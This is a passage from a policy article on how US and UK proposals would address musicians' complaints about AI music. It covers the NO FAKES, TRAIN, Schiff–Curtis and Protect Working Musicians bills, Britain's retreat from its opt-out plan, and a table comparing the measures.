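The bill could also help with the AI clauses in record contracts that managers have complained about. A licence to copy someone's voice would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically and last no more than ten years during the person's life, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*. A label could no longer use a vague clause to clone a singer's voice forever. These limits would apply only to new contracts, so an artist who signed away her voice in 2025 might not benefit.

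The letter's complaint about voices is also the easiest for technology companies to accept. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, with support from Hollywood, record companies and major technology firms, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer can block requests for famous singers, as Suno says it does, and still sell songs in anonymous voices. The bill would not require a licence for training. It might not even cover the song in Tift Merritt's style that Misha Angrist got from Suno, unless a court found the voice close enough to hers.

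Some senators raised concerns about the bill despite its unanimous approval. Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns, and Alex Padilla commented on the duties the bill would place on platforms, as Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reported. The bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote in late August, and the House committee had not taken up its version by late June. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and one of them, Thom Tillis, is leaving the Senate.

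### Finding out what a model learned from

Two disclosure proposals would help musicians find out whether a developer had trained on their work. Neither would forbid the training.

Under the TRAIN Act, a copyright owner could swear that she reasonably believed a developer had used her work and ask a court clerk for a subpoena. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would have to issue it, and the developer would have to hand over its records. A developer that refused would be presumed to have copied her work, though it could try to disprove this, according to Congress.wiki's *TRAIN Act*. A match in The Atlantic's search tool might help her show that her belief was reasonable.

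The procedure would add little against Suno, which has admitted copying nearly everything. It would be more useful against a company such as Google, which has said much less about its music data. But the copyright owner would have to keep the records confidential, so she could not publish a list for other musicians. A session drummer with no copyright in the recording could not use the procedure. A developer could also admit the copying and still plead fair use.

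The other proposal, the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act, would require developers to file a notice with the Register of Copyrights before releasing a model, detailing the copyrighted works in its training data, according to Johnson (2026), in *Adam Schiff And John Curtis Introduce Bill*. Schiff had proposed a similar law as a House member on 9 April 2024, a week after the ARA letter. If notices were public and complete, a musician could look for her songs without hiring a lawyer. But a company that scraped millions of files might struggle to identify who owned each one, and a list of web addresses alone would be of limited use to her.

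Senators introduced the TRAIN Act in July 2025 and the Schiff–Curtis bill in February 2026, and both were referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee upon introduction. Senators Peter Welch and Marsha Blackburn discussed the TRAIN Act with more than 20 artists in April 2026, according to Welch's office (*Welch and Blackburn Host 20+ Music Artists on Capitol Hill*, 2026). *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) still listed the TRAIN Act among the proposed bills after the November elections.

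### Bargaining as a group

American competition law generally stops independent musicians from negotiating prices together, because each counts as a separate business. A major label can bargain over millions of recordings, while a self-released singer usually must accept what a streaming service offers. The Protect Working Musicians Act would exempt independent artists, songwriters and small labels from this rule when they negotiate with dominant streaming platforms or AI developers, according to Houghton (2026), in *Trade Groups host Protect Working Musicians Act Online Forum*.

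ARA helped to host an online forum on the bill on 6 August 2026. Two years earlier, its director had said the group was not thinking about legislation. ARA evidently now thinks that musicians need some help from the law to get a fair price. It has not necessarily given up on voluntary agreements, since the bill would only let musicians negotiate and would not set the price.

How much the bill would help with AI depends on whether courts decide that developers need licences to train. If they do, thousands of independent artists could demand better terms together than any could alone. If training is fair use, a developer could refuse to negotiate and use their recordings anyway. The musicians could still bargain with streaming services over royalties and perhaps over the treatment of AI tracks. As of July 2026, the bill had just been reintroduced and had not become law.

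### What Congress did in September

Some copyright legislation advanced shortly before the elections. Kim (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026*, described a "great flurry" of activity in Congress and highlighted a pair of House and Senate bills. These were probably the bills described in Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*, which would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites. They might protect some music sales, but they would not settle whether a developer needs permission to train on a song.

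Congress has struggled to pass AI laws of any kind. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The Justice Department also sided with OpenAI that month in its copyright dispute with The New York Times, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Musicians who want a federal rule against unlicensed training may therefore face opposition from the administration too. Giella thought the next Congress might act on AI and copyright, because lawmakers of both parties want to regulate AI, but said copyright policy remained unclear.

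### Britain after the opt-out plan

Famous musicians have had a more visible success with the British government than with any AI company. On 18 March 2026, about a year after the silent album, the government said that the opt-out plan was no longer its preferred option. Others had also opposed the plan, so the artists cannot take all the credit. Headlines that Britain had "scrapped" the plan slightly overstated the government's position.

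The government has not yet chosen a replacement. In October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would launch the consultation on digital replicas it had planned for the summer. She asked about progress on labelling AI content, licensing for independent creators and a promised review of how creators can control their work online. She requested answers by 30 October.

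The review is also the government's main answer on disclosure. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* called for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government replied in August that it would look at best practice, which falls short of a legal duty. Auburn (2026) reported in *UK Music Urges Government Action on AI, Brexit and Funding* that in mid-November the industry body UK Music was still urging ministers to act on AI.

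### Which complaints the measures reach

| Measure | What it limits | Training | Imitation | Replacement | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandcamp and Tidal bans | Distribution | No | Partly | Yes, on those services | A little |
| Deezer removals | Distribution | No | No | A little | A little |
| Spotify badge | Labelling and recommendations | No | No | A little | A little |
| Certification | Training, if the firm applies | Yes | No | No | Through licences |
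| ELVIS Act (Tennessee law) | Copies of voices and likenesses | No | Yes | Only by clones | Through licences |
| NO FAKES (federal bill) | Copies of voices and likenesses | No | Yes | Only by clones | Through licences |
| TRAIN and Schiff–Curtis bills | Secrecy about training data | Reveal it | No | No | Indirectly |
| Protect Working Musicians Act (bill) | Nothing directly | If firms agree | If firms agree | If firms agree | Yes, for independents |

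The bans do the most to protect musicians from being replaced, but they apply only to music uploaded to Bandcamp or Tidal. They do not help a composer when a film-maker generates an advert's background music instead of hiring her. A voice law does not help her either if the music has no singer, and certification would only assure the film-maker that other musicians had given permission for the training.

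The ARA pledge would apply here because it covers the developer as well as the streaming service. But the developer earns money from that film-maker, so it has a good reason not to sign.
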